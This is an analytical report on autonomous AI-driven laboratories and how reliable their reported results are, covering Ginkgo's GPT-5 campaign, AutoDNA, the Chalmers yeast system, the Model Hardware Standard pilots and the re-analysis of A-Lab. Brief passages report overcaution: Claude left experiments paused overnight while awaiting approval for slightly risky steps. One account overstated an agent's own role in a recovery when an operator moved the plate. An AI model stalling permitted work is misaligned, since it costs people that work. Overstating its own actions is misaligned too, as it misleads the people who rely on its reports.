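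Smith and colleagues found two plates with fundamental design flaws. In one design, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of base buffer to make room for more reagents. The laboratory's dispenser adds 2 microlitres of this buffer to every well as a standard step. If a design listed no buffer, for example, the volumes in the file could still add up to 20 microlitres, but the well would receive 22. Smith and colleagues don't give the actual volumes, but they confirm that the wells held more than 20 microlitres. They changed the validation to block this error.

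Scientific American describes a negative volume of water, which seems to be the same error. In its account, laboratory staff saw the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume. Smith and colleagues write that they discovered the flaws after the plates had run. If both accounts are about the same plate, they disagree on whether the flaw went unnoticed until after the run or staff knew about it and chose to proceed.

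The other flaw was in code that GPT-5 wrote to convert nanolitres to microlitres. The code should have divided by 1,000 but used the wrong power of ten. The only added reagents that reached the wells were glucose and ribose, and the plate made no protein.

A plate that makes no protein is easy to notice. But if the bug had halved the volume of a single reagent, all 78 mixtures might have given believable readings, and GPT-5 would have used them to design the next plates. There may therefore have been more flawed plates than the two that people found.

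The rate of two in 480 also leaves out the designs that never ran. For each step, the team generated twice as many designs as it needed, about 960 in total, because some failed validation. The main text doesn't report how many failed, so the share of GPT-5's designs that were invalid could be anywhere from close to the reported rate to about half. Smith and colleagues say that hallucinations were "quite rare" and partly credit the validation. The reported rate therefore describes GPT-5 and the filter together, and even that rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 1.5%.

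The team also had to choose among the designs that passed. In Steps 0 to 2, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, critiqued and scored them. The team chose at random in Steps 3 and 4 and used the experts' rubric in Step 5. Some of the best mixtures came from designs that the second model had scored poorly, and costs kept falling in the steps without scoring. These results give little support for using a second model's opinion of a design in place of a person's.

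### What the $422 figure measures

The benchmark was a recipe that Olsen and colleagues, from Michael Jewett's laboratory, published as a preprint in August 2025. A litre of their mixture cost $1,676 and yielded 2.4 grams of protein, which works out to $698 per gram. The cheapest GPT-5 recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less.

At $422 per gram and a titer of 3.04 grams per litre, the new mixture cost about $1,283 per litre. That was 23% less per litre than the old mixture, and it produced 27% more protein. Smith and colleagues report that the cost of reagents alone fell from $60 to $26 per gram. If the $26 is for the cheapest recipe, the savings per litre were about $65 on reagents and about $328 on lysate and DNA.

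That matters for judging GPT-5's share, because all six of the best recipes contain the same amounts of lysate and DNA, both lower than in the benchmark. The paper's methods section lists these amounts as standard for every reaction unless otherwise noted, so they look like part of the protocol that people wrote. If the cheapest recipe had kept its titer but had the benchmark's lysate and DNA costs, it would have cost about $530 per gram, 24% below the benchmark. This estimate is rough, since more lysate might have changed the titer.

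The comparison also relies on Olsen's published results, which were obtained with another laboratory's lysate. Smith and colleagues priced their own lysate at Olsen's unit cost, although they had changed how they made it. The two recipes are therefore compared at the same lysate price, but the comparison doesn't show what Ginkgo's lysate costs to produce or how Olsen's recipe would perform with it.

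Another complication is the container. The loop searched in 384-well plates, but the $422 figure comes from 2-millilitre tubes, which staff tested by hand.

| Recipe | Cost in tubes ($/g) | Titer in tubes (g/L) | Titer in 96-well plates (g/L) | Titer in 384-well plates (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen's benchmark | 698 | 2.39 | not given | about 0.25 |
| 1777863_77 | 422 | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
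| 1784943_26 | 425 | 3.01 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 1793122_35 | 430 | 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.72 |
| 1793665_74 | 446 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 0.49 |
| 1793119_36 | 466 | 2.77 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| 1794089_36 | 470 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 0.53 |

The cheapest recipe in tubes has the lowest titer of the six in both kinds of plate, and the recipe that comes last in tubes comes first in 96-well plates. Smith and colleagues think oxygen is the likely reason, since a reaction in a tube has five times as much surface for its volume as one in a 384-well plate. They also shook the tubes but not most of the 384-well plates. The $422 recipe would cost about $4,400 per gram in a 384-well plate.

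Some of the differences in the table are too small to trust. In 384-well plates, recipe 1793119_36 has a standard deviation of 0.58 around its average of 0.78, so its lead over 1793122_35 may be due to chance. In tubes, the top three costs are within $8 of each other, but the spread between replicates makes the $422 figure uncertain by about $20. Because the authors picked the six recipes as the best, these recipes can't show how well results in plates predict results in tubes across all 29,527 mixtures.

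Still, the table fits the pattern that theory predicts for a proxy measure. The recipe numbers probably run in order of date, though Smith and colleagues don't say so. If they do, the later recipes made much more protein in plates but no more in tubes, and the loop kept improving the quantity it measured after the quantity in the headline had stopped improving. This is progress for a laboratory that intends to run its reactions in plates, and Smith and colleagues recommend 1793122_35 as the most balanced recipe.

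The team also tested recipe 1793119_36 on twelve other proteins. Six showed up on a gel, the standard way to check whether a reaction has made a visible amount of protein. An assay that detects a small tag attached to each protein found nine, and neither test detected the other three. The team didn't report how Olsen's recipe performed on the same twelve, so the failures could be due to the recipe or to proteins that are hard to make. The first limitation OpenAI lists is that the study relied on one protein and one cell-free system.

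### Who did what in Boston

In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty says that humans set the objective and the limits, GPT-5 worked out the details of the experiments, and the automated laboratory ran them. Ginkgo's staff also wrote every machine protocol. They could have let GPT-5 write the protocols, but decided to limit it to choosing mixtures within a fixed procedure.

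The division of labour between GPT-5 and laboratory staff is clearest in Step 0, when identical wells on the same plate gave readings that varied by more than 40%. GPT-5 flagged this variation as a problem in its notebook entries, but fixing the cause required physical access to the stock solutions. Staff diluted some so the dispenser could handle them more accurately, changed others to stop ingredients settling out, and tested the results by hand. The typical variation fell to 17%.

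GPT-5 also proposed reagents that were not on its list. It proposed so many that the team had it rank them, then bought those that were for sale. The best recipes included several of these reagents. The team did not test most of the enzymes it proposed because they were not commercially available.

Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as "primarily limited" to preparing, loading and unloading materials, but their credits list eight people who prepared and loaded materials and did the manual experiments, and six more who provided remote monitoring support. Other staff made the lysate, DNA and stock solutions.

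The largest improvement came in Step 3, but too much changed at once to say what caused it. GPT-5 gained access to the internet, a computer, analysis software, fuller data and Olsen's preprint, which included the recipe it was meant to beat. Between Steps 2 and 3, Ginkgo also switched to a different DNA plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries the gene) and improved its lysate. OpenAI's announcement links the record to the tools and papers, and mentions "protocol improvements" only among the limitations. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that the new DNA and lysate make the gains difficult to attribute. Rerunning the best Step 2 mixtures with the new materials on a few plates could have helped separate the causes, but the team reports no such test.

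The best evidence for GPT-5's own contribution comes from before Step 3. Cell-free mixtures need the building blocks of RNA, and the ready-to-use forms are expensive. GPT-5 suggested replacing them with cheaper precursors and adding ribose and potassium phosphate. All of these are important in Olsen's recipe, which GPT-5 had not yet received. But its list of priorities did not include nicotinamide, which is in Olsen's recipe and all six final recipes. Jewett told *Nature* that the resulting recipe was "broadly similar" to his own and that it was hard to know how much his laboratory's published work had helped.

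GPT-5 also generated general lessons from the results, which need more caution. In Step 5, mixtures with spermidine, a cheap compound that stabilises nucleic acids according to GPT-5, had a median titer of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for mixtures without it. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures got spermidine. If it tended to add spermidine to mixtures that were already good, the compound would look useful even if it did nothing. The two cheapest recipes in tubes contain no spermidine. Smith and colleagues call these lessons plausible but in need of further experiments.

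### The missing rival

Smith and colleagues don't report running any other optimiser for comparison. The "random" selection in Steps 3 and 4 chose among designs that GPT-5 had already made, so it doesn't provide that comparison. A fair test would have given Bayesian optimisation the same reagents, lysate and number of plates. In the replayed datasets that Akke and colleagues used, language models had no clear advantage over the average statistical method, so there is no strong reason to assume that GPT-5 would have done better.

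The comparison is more important because the GPT-5 campaign tested about 24 times as many combinations as Olsen and colleagues, who tested 1,231 according to Buntz. Smith and colleagues believe that experiments at this scale and speed would not have been possible without a laboratory driven by a language model. But much of the speed came from the robots, which would have run plates designed by a statistical method just as fast.

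It is also unclear how much GPT-5 learned from its results, because its campaign lacked a control that would show this. GPT-5 had no data at step 0, but that step is a poor baseline because the stocks, reagents, DNA and lysate all changed afterwards. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026) tested the effect of feedback directly, in a search for treatments that change how cells look under a microscope. It compared an agent that received experimental feedback with a baseline that relied only on its training. Over 800 replicated experiments, feedback improved the rate of discovery by 53.4%, which is evidence that agents can learn from a loop.

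### AutoDNA

The Ginkgo team kept GPT-5 away from the machine protocols. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives its agents much more freedom. They search the literature, choose reagents, write the procedure and the code that controls the instruments, and revise the procedure when results are poor. *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026, and *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version.

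In that version, six agents divide the work. Four plan the experiments, propose improvements, read papers and track reagents. The fifth reads each instrument's documentation and turns the instrument's functions into small commands, such as "set temperature" and "start" for a thermal cycler, a machine that heats and cools samples. It then combines these commands into a program. The sixth schedules the program, runs it and checks the results.

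The team tested whether these commands were useful on a common method for detecting a particular DNA sequence. Without them, the coding agent produced only an outline that no machine could run, but with them it wrote a working program. It also added an unrequested step, closing the tubes before heating to prevent evaporation. It detected that its program had left out a transfer, an error that would have made the instruments heat and measure empty wells. The automated test agreed with a manual one on which samples were positive.

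These examples of an agent filling in unwritten laboratory knowledge are encouraging. But they are single cases that the builders chose to describe, and they don't show how often the agent leaves out a necessary step without noticing.

AutoDNA then had to improve a method for building DNA one letter at a time with an enzyme. Over five rounds, the agents selected a washing buffer, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. The yield per letter rose from 93% to about 98%. When the agents tried to shorten the reaction, the yield fell and they stopped. A separate gel analysis of an eight-letter strand made with the optimised process gave an average yield of 97.7% per letter. Wu and colleagues call this comparable to a published result that people had optimised by hand. At that yield, about 83% of eight-letter strands would be complete, but only about 10% of 100-letter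 strands.

Scheduling similar experiments to run together, rather than one after another, cut the total time for one set from 1,435 minutes to 399. The agents can also move a procedure to another machine, for instance by rewriting the program to use a thermal cycler when the heater is busy. That saves time but adds a source of variation that a scientist comparing the results would need to know about.

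In its largest demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital data in DNA and read it back. Wu and colleagues reported that this took more than 9,300 hardware steps. A Japanese news article, 中村's *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (2026), gives 11,382 operations for the *Nature* version and reports that the system recovered the data without error. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), a less reliable source, adds that AutoDNA ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster and identified a cancer mutation that doctors had already detected. A single success over so many operations is impressive, but neither article gives the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether the system nearly always finishes or finishes, say, one time in five.

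People still restock the reagents and maintain the machines. 中村 also stresses that the laboratory performs particular experiments with equipment that people have prepared, rather than any research someone requests. Within those limits, AutoDNA leaves fewer decisions to people than the Ginkgo campaign did. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's builders, contrasts it with systems in which human experts still have to configure the instruments. Checking the agents' code is therefore more important, since an error in it can change what a machine does as well as what goes into a well.

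### The Chalmers yeast system

A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gave its language model a smaller role. The group includes Ross King, who led the Adam and Eve projects. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and Naval, 2026), published in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, presents the system, and The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes how it worked.

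The hypotheses came mainly from logical rules. The team assembled about 60,000 facts about yeast, and a program searched them for rules that a person can read. Combining these rules with measurements of the chemicals inside yeast cells produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The language model then designed experiments that the laboratory could carry out and translated them into machine instructions. Robots grew the yeast under chemical stress, and a mass spectrometer measured the cells' contents at the end.

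The system generated 1,933 ideas, but the researchers selected hypotheses about only five amino acids for testing. The Brighter Side's summary is therefore wrong to say that the laboratory tested "thousands of possible biological relationships". Some of the predictions failed. For example, arginine did not protect yeast from lithium. Glutamate made the cells more sensitive to a compound called spermine, but it didn't build up inside them as the system had predicted, so the system's explanation for the effect was probably wrong.

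The most interesting result followed the system's incorrect prediction that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid. The researchers fed the new chemical measurements back into the software, which ranked other compounds that might explain resistance and pointed to aminoadipate, a compound involved in making and breaking down lysine. In a new experiment, growth under formic acid improved by about 7% for each extra millimole of aminoadipate per litre. This result is more convincing than a pattern found in the original measurements would be, because the idea was tested on new data.

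The system stores failed predictions alongside successful ones. In one case it proposed that proline would affect resistance to formic acid, but the database already held contradictory measurements from an earlier experiment that had used proline as a control. The system therefore gave the new experiment a lower priority. A laboratory that kept only its successes would have used a run to test the idea.

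At Chalmers, people still set the scientific scope and the safety limits, chose which hypotheses to pursue, carried plates between workstations and replaced supplies. Someone carrying a plate may notice a crack or a cloudy well, so the manual steps may have preserved some of the informal checks that fuller automation removes.

### How much a builder's report can establish

Reports like these are good evidence that something is possible. GPT-5 designed mixtures that made protein, and AutoDNA's agents wrote code that ran real instruments. Either fact would be hard to establish without building the laboratory, and the builders know details that outsiders could not discover, such as which stock solutions were settling out.

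These reports are much weaker evidence about reliability, because a failure rate requires a count of everything tried. For Ginkgo, that count would include the designs that failed validation and the times staff stepped in, and for AutoDNA, the storage runs that didn't finish. A campaign that produced nothing useful is also less likely to become a paper, so even a complete set of published reports would make these laboratories look more dependable than they are.

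The builders have commercial interests too. Everyone who wrote the Ginkgo paper is a current or former employee of Ginkgo or OpenAI, which paid for the work. The improved mixture is now on sale, and in March 2026 Ginkgo opened its cloud laboratory to outside customers, from $39 per run. These interests are a reason to give more weight to the problems the paper reports, such as the 40% variation in Step 0 and the failure to detect three proteins, than to its claim that the laboratory performed "remarkably well".

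Ginkgo and OpenAI have released their validation code, and the AutoDNA team has released its code, sequencing data and agent outputs. Outsiders can use these to look for mistakes in the analysis, but not to find out whether a recipe works in another laboratory. To test the protein result, another laboratory could compare the $422 recipe with Olsen's, using the same lysate and the same type of tube on the same day. This would take a few dozen reactions, while the campaign used tens of thousands.

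## Trials of agents operating and watching instruments

GPT-5 received its results from the Ginkgo laboratory only after a batch of plates had finished. An agent that reads instruments during an experiment could correct a run that is going wrong, but it has to act on readings that may be late, missing or misleading. Several laboratories tested such agents in 2026 with the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for connecting agents to physical devices. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, began the project with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, and opened a research preview on 27 August 2026.

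Anthropic and its partners chose which pilots to publish, so their accounts have the same limitations as other builders' reports, though they openly describe several failures. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' accounts by the technology company noze, says the specification was still not public two days after the launch. Outsiders therefore could not check how it enforces its limits.

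### From a reading to a command

In MHS, each device's driver accepts "read" commands, which get a value, and "write" commands, which set one. A made-up incubator example shows how a reading leads to a command.

1. A user connects the incubator and describes it in ordinary language, by typing notes (or "tags") into the driver or by answering an agent's questions. The notes cover things that code may not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm.
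2. The driver turns this information into a reference file, which lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.
3. The agent finds the incubator on the network and reads the file.
4. It sends a read command. The driver queries the incubator in the manufacturer's own format and returns 36.2 °C.
5. The protocol needs 37 °C, so the agent sends a write command to raise the set point.
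6. The driver compares the new set point with the limits, then passes it on or refuses it.
7. The agent reads the temperature again.

The last step matters because a device can accept a command and still not carry it out. If the heater has burned out, the set point changes to 37 °C but the temperature stays the same.

An agent can send these commands in three ways. It can use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from 2024 that lets a model call outside software as a tool. It can type them at the command line, as a programmer would. It can also use a code file, a program that can send many commands to several devices.

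The route affects how much data reaches the model. With tool calls or typed commands, each reply can go straight into the text the model works from, while a code file can read a sensor thousands of times and return a one-line summary. Some summarising is unavoidable, since a camera taking 30 images a second produces 1,800 a minute, but whoever writes the summary decides which faults the model can detect.

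Laboratories already had a common language for instruments in SiLA 2, an open standard from 2018. noze thinks the main novelty of MHS is a device description that is written for a model to read and includes physical constraints and safety limits.

### Who writes the safety limits

The people who set up a device supply the safety information. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, engineers determined the agent's operating limits, according to The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process*. Anthropic's description of the set-up process doesn't include a check by a second person.

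QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes bounds, interlocks and emergency stops that MHS enforces at the hardware interface, whatever the model does. At Janelia, the same protection stops an agent from using too much laser power and bleaching a sample, according to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an independent blog essay drafted with help from ChatGPT. A QuEra press release (2026) says agents work within these limits "by default", which leaves open whether a user can switch the limits off.

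But enforcement can't correct a wrong limit. Suppose a user types "keep the laser under 50", meaning 50% of full power, and the driver records 50 milliwatts. If full power is 20 milliwatts, the driver will allow every setting, because none exceeds the recorded limit.

A description can also go out of date, for example when someone fits a heavier gripper to a robot arm without updating the recorded weight. Even if the limits are right, the description of a command may be wrong. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that a "read" isn't always harmless, because some measurements use up material or expose a specimen.

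The harm from a wrong description depends on what other protection the device has. A separate cut-out inside the laser would still work, but if the only limit comes from the user's text, one typing mistake can remove it. Without the specification, it is unclear which limits come from the manufacturer's hardware and which from the tags. A laboratory can find some mistakes by sending a command slightly above each intended limit, with no sample loaded. In the laser example, the driver would accept a command of 11 milliwatts, which would reveal the error.

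The EU's Machinery Regulation will start to cover AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

### Reasoning at every step or writing a script

An agent can read, reason and send a command at every step, or it can write a program that runs on its own. Anthropic saw Claude move from the first approach to the second while aligning a laser. Claude repeatedly adjusted the laser and used a camera to see how the beam had moved. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

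A language model usually takes seconds to decide on a step, while a script can act in milliseconds. Even a script is too slow for some work, such as holding QuEra's laser steady. Electronics make corrections to the laser within microseconds, and the agent's script only supervises the electronics.

A fixed script also does the same thing each time it receives the same readings, and an engineer can inspect it before it runs. A language model may respond differently to the same readings, so its past successes are weaker evidence about the next run.

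The agent's advantage over a fixed script is in situations that nobody planned for. QuEra's engineers found that their hand-written script handled only the faults they had thought to list. A script written by an agent has the same limitation, though its list may be longer because the agent can test faults all night. An agent that is still present when a fault occurs can try something new, which may solve the problem or make it worse.

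Automata (2026), a laboratory automation company, combines the two approaches. Its scheduling software runs a planned protocol and calls Claude when something goes wrong. In a demonstration, a robot arm reached for a rack of tubes that wasn't there. The system used cameras to find the rack in the centrifuge, and Claude proposed moving it to the scanner and repeating the scan. The scheduler assessed the proposal, replanned the run and continued without an operator. Automata links about 80% of its robot-arm errors to misplaced labware, but it describes only this example and gives no success rate.

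### Relocking a laser

QuEra's pilot has the most detailed numbers. QuEra's computers control atoms with lasers that must hold their frequency to roughly one part in a trillion. Vibration or a temperature change can break this "lock". It is hard to restore because the laser can settle at several wavelengths, and after a disturbance it may stay steady at the wrong one and look locked.

QuEra gave Claude a test bench with about $0.7 million of hardware. According to noze, four instances of Claude divided the work. One proposed an improvement to the recovery script, another coded it, a third ran it on the laser, and the last read the log and decided what to change. After hundreds of rounds overnight, the script restored the lock 96% of the time. QuEra then tested a script 100 times on each of seven kinds of fault, with no agent involved and no information given to the script about what had gone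 wrong.

| Method | Success rate | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Expert working by hand | not given | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Earlier hand-written script | 58% | about 150 seconds |
| Script written by Claude | 99.3% (695 of 700) | 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for easier faults, about 10 to 14 for the hardest |

The comparison with 58% needs some caution. The figure comes from noze and appears in neither QuEra's post nor its press release, and noze doesn't specify whether the old script faced the same seven kinds of fault. QuEra says the old script took two to three weeks to write, while noze says it took several months.

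The 99.3% figure is better supported, at least for the faults that QuEra induced. Five failures in 700 give a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of about 0.2% to 1.7%. That interval is valid only if the failures were independent, but QuEra traces all five to one unspecified condition of the test bench. The script would fail more often on a machine that was often in that condition. If all five failures involved the same kind of fault, the script's success rate for that kind was only 95%.

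The laser also provided an unplanned, more realistic test. The bench stood in a working laboratory with people walking past, and over several weeks the laser jumped to another wavelength 43 times on its own. The system recovered every time. That is encouraging, but a system that fails 7% of the time would still recover from 43 faults in a row about one time in twenty, and these faults were all of the same general kind.

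Other laboratories could copy the script's test for success, which requires both a signal that the laser is locked and a separate measurement of its absolute wavelength, so a stable lock at the wrong wavelength doesn't count. The script did not report success in any of the five failures.

Engineers still had a lot of work to do during development. One of them repeatedly stopped the agent before it spent effort on results that looked right but were wrong. noze reports that Claude could not diagnose problems with the physical hardware, and that some experiments stayed paused overnight because Claude was waiting for a person to approve a step it considered slightly risky.

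Claude also tuned the twelve settings that determine how well the laser holds its lock, and it remained in the loop for this work. According to noze, the error signal it was minimising fell from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts. The laser had been losing its lock 1.6 times an hour, but it did not lose it at all in a 19-hour test after the tuning.

The error signal is a proxy measure, so QuEra used an instrument that the agent could not influence to compare Claude's settings with a specialist's manual tuning. The two were indistinguishable over most of the measured range, but Claude's settings almost eliminated a resonance near 220 kilohertz that the manual tuning had left. The improvement was therefore real, but the tenfold drop in the error signal does not mean that the laser performed ten times better than it did with the specialist's tuning.

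### Late and missing readings

A pilot at the University of Washington shows why the timing of data matters. Its agent monitors qPCR, which copies a chosen piece of DNA through repeated cycles of heating and cooling. The sample glows more brightly as the copies build up, and the agent uses the brightness curve to judge when to stop. In Anthropic's summary, the agent halts the run. In the fuller description in *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, the agent asks the researcher whether to stop and, if told to, halts the reaction and cools the sample to 4 °C.

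The amount of DNA can double in each cycle. If a reading arrives two cycles late, or the researcher takes two cycles to answer, the sample may contain four times as much DNA as the curve shows. This failure is a prediction, since neither account reports a late stop.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested some cases of missing data directly. They connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras across three computers with incompatible interfaces. Writing the drivers and the software to coordinate them took about eight hours; a vendor usually needs several weeks. The team then created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

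These are the right faults to test, but six successes are not many. A system that missed 39% of faults would catch six in a row about one time in twenty. Faults present at the start are also easier to handle than faults that occur during a run. If a camera disconnects while the arm is carrying a plate, blocking the next command leaves the plate in mid-air. The software needs a safe way to finish the movement, and the six reported tests don't show whether it has one.

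### Stale state and two controllers

Software keeps a record of the equipment's state, such as which plate is in the reader or how hot a block is. The record becomes stale when the software doesn't update it after the equipment changes.

In Janelia's microscopy pilot, the neuroscientist Virginie Ruetten uses more than 20 instruments for her zebrafish experiments, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other*. She used to start seven programs from different vendors in a fixed order. MHS replaced them with a single set of values in shared memory that any connected program can read. Adding a camera now takes minutes instead of days.

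If a program that updates one of those values crashes, the last value may stay in memory and look the same as a fresh one. A time stamp lets other programs reject old values, but the maximum age allowed has to suit the measurement. A room temperature from ten seconds ago is usually fine, but relying on a moving microscope stage's position from ten seconds ago could cause a collision.

Two controllers can conflict even when both have fresh data. For example, an agent's script might heat a block to 60 °C while a technician at the front panel sets it to 25 °C for cleaning. Both settings are within the limits, and the script may keep reversing the technician's change. One solution is to let a controller reserve the device, so that the driver refuses commands from anyone else until the reservation ends. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports a complaint by the designers of a rival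 protocol that SiLA 2 has no such reservation.

Carnegie Mellon's test with a busy plate reader covers a simple version of this problem. The university's robot arm could create a harder one, because it moves when its scheduler finds a job file in a folder. A file left over from a crashed run could start the arm after a restart, while another program's record shows the arm as idle.

Neither noze nor Anthropic describes an accident in the pilots caused by stale state or conflicting commands, so these risks are expected rather than observed. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recommends testing for them and reporting the results separately from the agent's task completion rate. Otherwise, hundreds of routine successes could hide a failure in the few runs where two controllers sent conflicting commands.

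### Foam that looked like a software error

The clearest mistake in the pilots happened at the drug company Genentech, where researchers used Claude to automate the BCA assay, a standard way to measure the total protein in a sample. A liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader had to work together. Claude had to find the best pipetting speeds for water and for a thicker protein solution. It settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, which Genentech's automation experts considered reasonable. It also recovered on its own from failed attempts to pick up pipette tips.

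Then the protein solution formed bubbles, which distort the volume that a pipette draws up, interfere with the sensor that finds the liquid's surface and spoil the final optical reading. Claude treated the resulting error as a software problem and tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more foam. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) reports that human experts had to intervene and tell Claude to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed that advice for the rest of the run, and the team then added the lesson to a set of reusable instructions.

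Retrying makes sense when a network message is lost, but the same error code can also have a physical cause. A limit of one retry per well would have limited the damage here even if Claude knew nothing about foam. But fixing the problem required knowing how the liquid behaves.

People can misread physical effects too. Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory automation company, ran 9,143 test dispenses to build a better model of pipetting precision. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that about a third of the variation turned out to come from evaporation at the edges of the plates. The team then changed the experiment, for example by randomising the order in which it filled the wells.

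An agent that only watches instruments may help find causes like these. R&D World describes a demonstration by the instrument maker Tecan, whose AI system searched 28 days of data from a group of machines and found that failures to detect liquid levels were more common at higher operating temperatures. This gives an engineer somewhere to start investigating, though something else that changes with temperature, such as how hard the machines are working, could explain the link.

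### Recoveries that hide a fault

A successful recovery can remove the signs that something went wrong. In Automata's demonstration, the rack ended up in the right place and the run continued. But if a rack was in the centrifuge by mistake, the machine may have spun the tubes at the wrong time, and a camera that confirms the rack's position can't detect that. Automata reports no damaged samples, so this failure is predicted rather than observed. Automata's control room displays the recovery, but this helps only if someone checks the display before using the results.

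Automatic recovery could also hide a machine that is wearing out. If a laser loses its lock once a day in January and once an hour in March, a script that restores it in six seconds makes both months look normal. The expert who used to drive in at night would have noticed the difference. A laboratory can still detect the change by counting recoveries and alerting someone when the rate rises.

At Carnegie Mellon, the agent corrected its own experiment while measuring a dose-response curve, which shows how an effect changes with concentration. The experiment used a coloured dye in place of a drug. The readings reached their upper limit at high concentrations, and the curve fitted them poorly, with an R² below 0.9 (an R² of 1 means the points lie exactly on the curve). The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre and accepted the second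 result without asking anyone. The team had designed the system to make this decision, and an expert would probably have made it too.

Repeating an experiment until the curve fits can also result in accepting bad data. If a faulty assay produces a good fit by luck one time in five, it has a 49% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. A scientist who sees only the accepted curve cannot know about the other attempts, so the laboratory needs to keep the data from every discarded plate.

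Descriptions of a recovery can also leave out the people involved. In one case, a camera in Tetsuwan's laboratory detected bubbles in a tube. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, Anthropic's announcement described the agent finding a centrifuge on the network and sending it commands. In Tetsuwan's own account, the system messaged an operator, who carried the sealed plate to the centrifuge and back.

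## Independent re-analysis of results from an autonomous laboratory

A-Lab is a robotic powder laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Outside chemists re-analyzed its measurements one compound at a time and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. Its builders later corrected their paper, but they maintain that the laboratory made most of the compounds they had reported.

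### Seventeen days of baking powders

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The team chose the targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. They looked for compounds that should be stable or nearly stable and were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of about 200,000 entries for known crystals. They dropped any that would react with air and kept those whose starting powders were easy to get.

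For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five mixtures of starting powders, and a second model proposed a baking temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground up the product and took an eight-minute X-ray scan. If no recipe produced a sample that was more than half target material, an algorithm called ARROWS3 used the results to design further attempts.

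Only that last stage was a closed loop. ARROWS3 assumes that solids react two at a time. It repeats a failed recipe at 300 °C lower to identify the intermediate compounds, then searches for starting powders that avoid the intermediates that leave little energy to drive the final reaction. For the target CaFe2P2O9, the first route formed two phosphates that left only 8 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate that left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

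By the corrected count, 30 of the 36 successes came from recipes based on the literature and only six from the loop, through ARROWS3.

### How the software graded a sample

A-Lab judged each sample by powder X-ray diffraction. The atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced planes, and X-rays that reflect from neighbouring planes reinforce each other only at certain angles:

2d sin θ = λ

Here d is the distance between planes, λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, and 2θ is the angle through which the beam turns. A powder contains grains that face in every direction, so a detector that sweeps through the angles records a row of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between planes, and their heights depend on which atoms occupy which positions, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

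A baked powder is often a mixture of compounds whose patterns overlap. The first piece of software, a neural network, identified the phases, which are the distinct crystalline compounds in the sample. The team trained a separate network for each target, using simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds that share its elements. The laboratory had no measured pattern for the target, so the team calculated one from its predicted structure. To estimate confidence, the software ran the network 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, and counted how many runs gave the same result. All 100 runs used the same trained network, so they could all make the same mistake.

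The second piece of software carried out Rietveld refinement, the standard way to check such an identification. This method uses a model of the crystals in the sample to calculate the whole pattern they should produce, then adjusts the model until the calculated curve is as close as possible to the measured one. It can adjust, for example, the size of each crystal's repeating block of atoms (its unit cell) and the amount of each phase. The final amounts give the yield. An expert normally decides what to adjust and in what order. At A-Lab, a program trained by reinforcement learning made those decisions to minimize the mismatch between the two curves.

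A small mismatch between a model and the data shows that the two are compatible, but it doesn't rule out another model that fits equally well. If a program starts with the target in its model, nothing prompts it to search for alternatives.

### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the A-Lab paper's analysis on X soon after the paper appeared. He then re-examined all the claimed compounds with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reports four kinds of error among the 36 compounds that A-Lab's team had classed as full successes.

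| Error | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to show what the sample contains | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound is correct but already in the ICSD | 3 |

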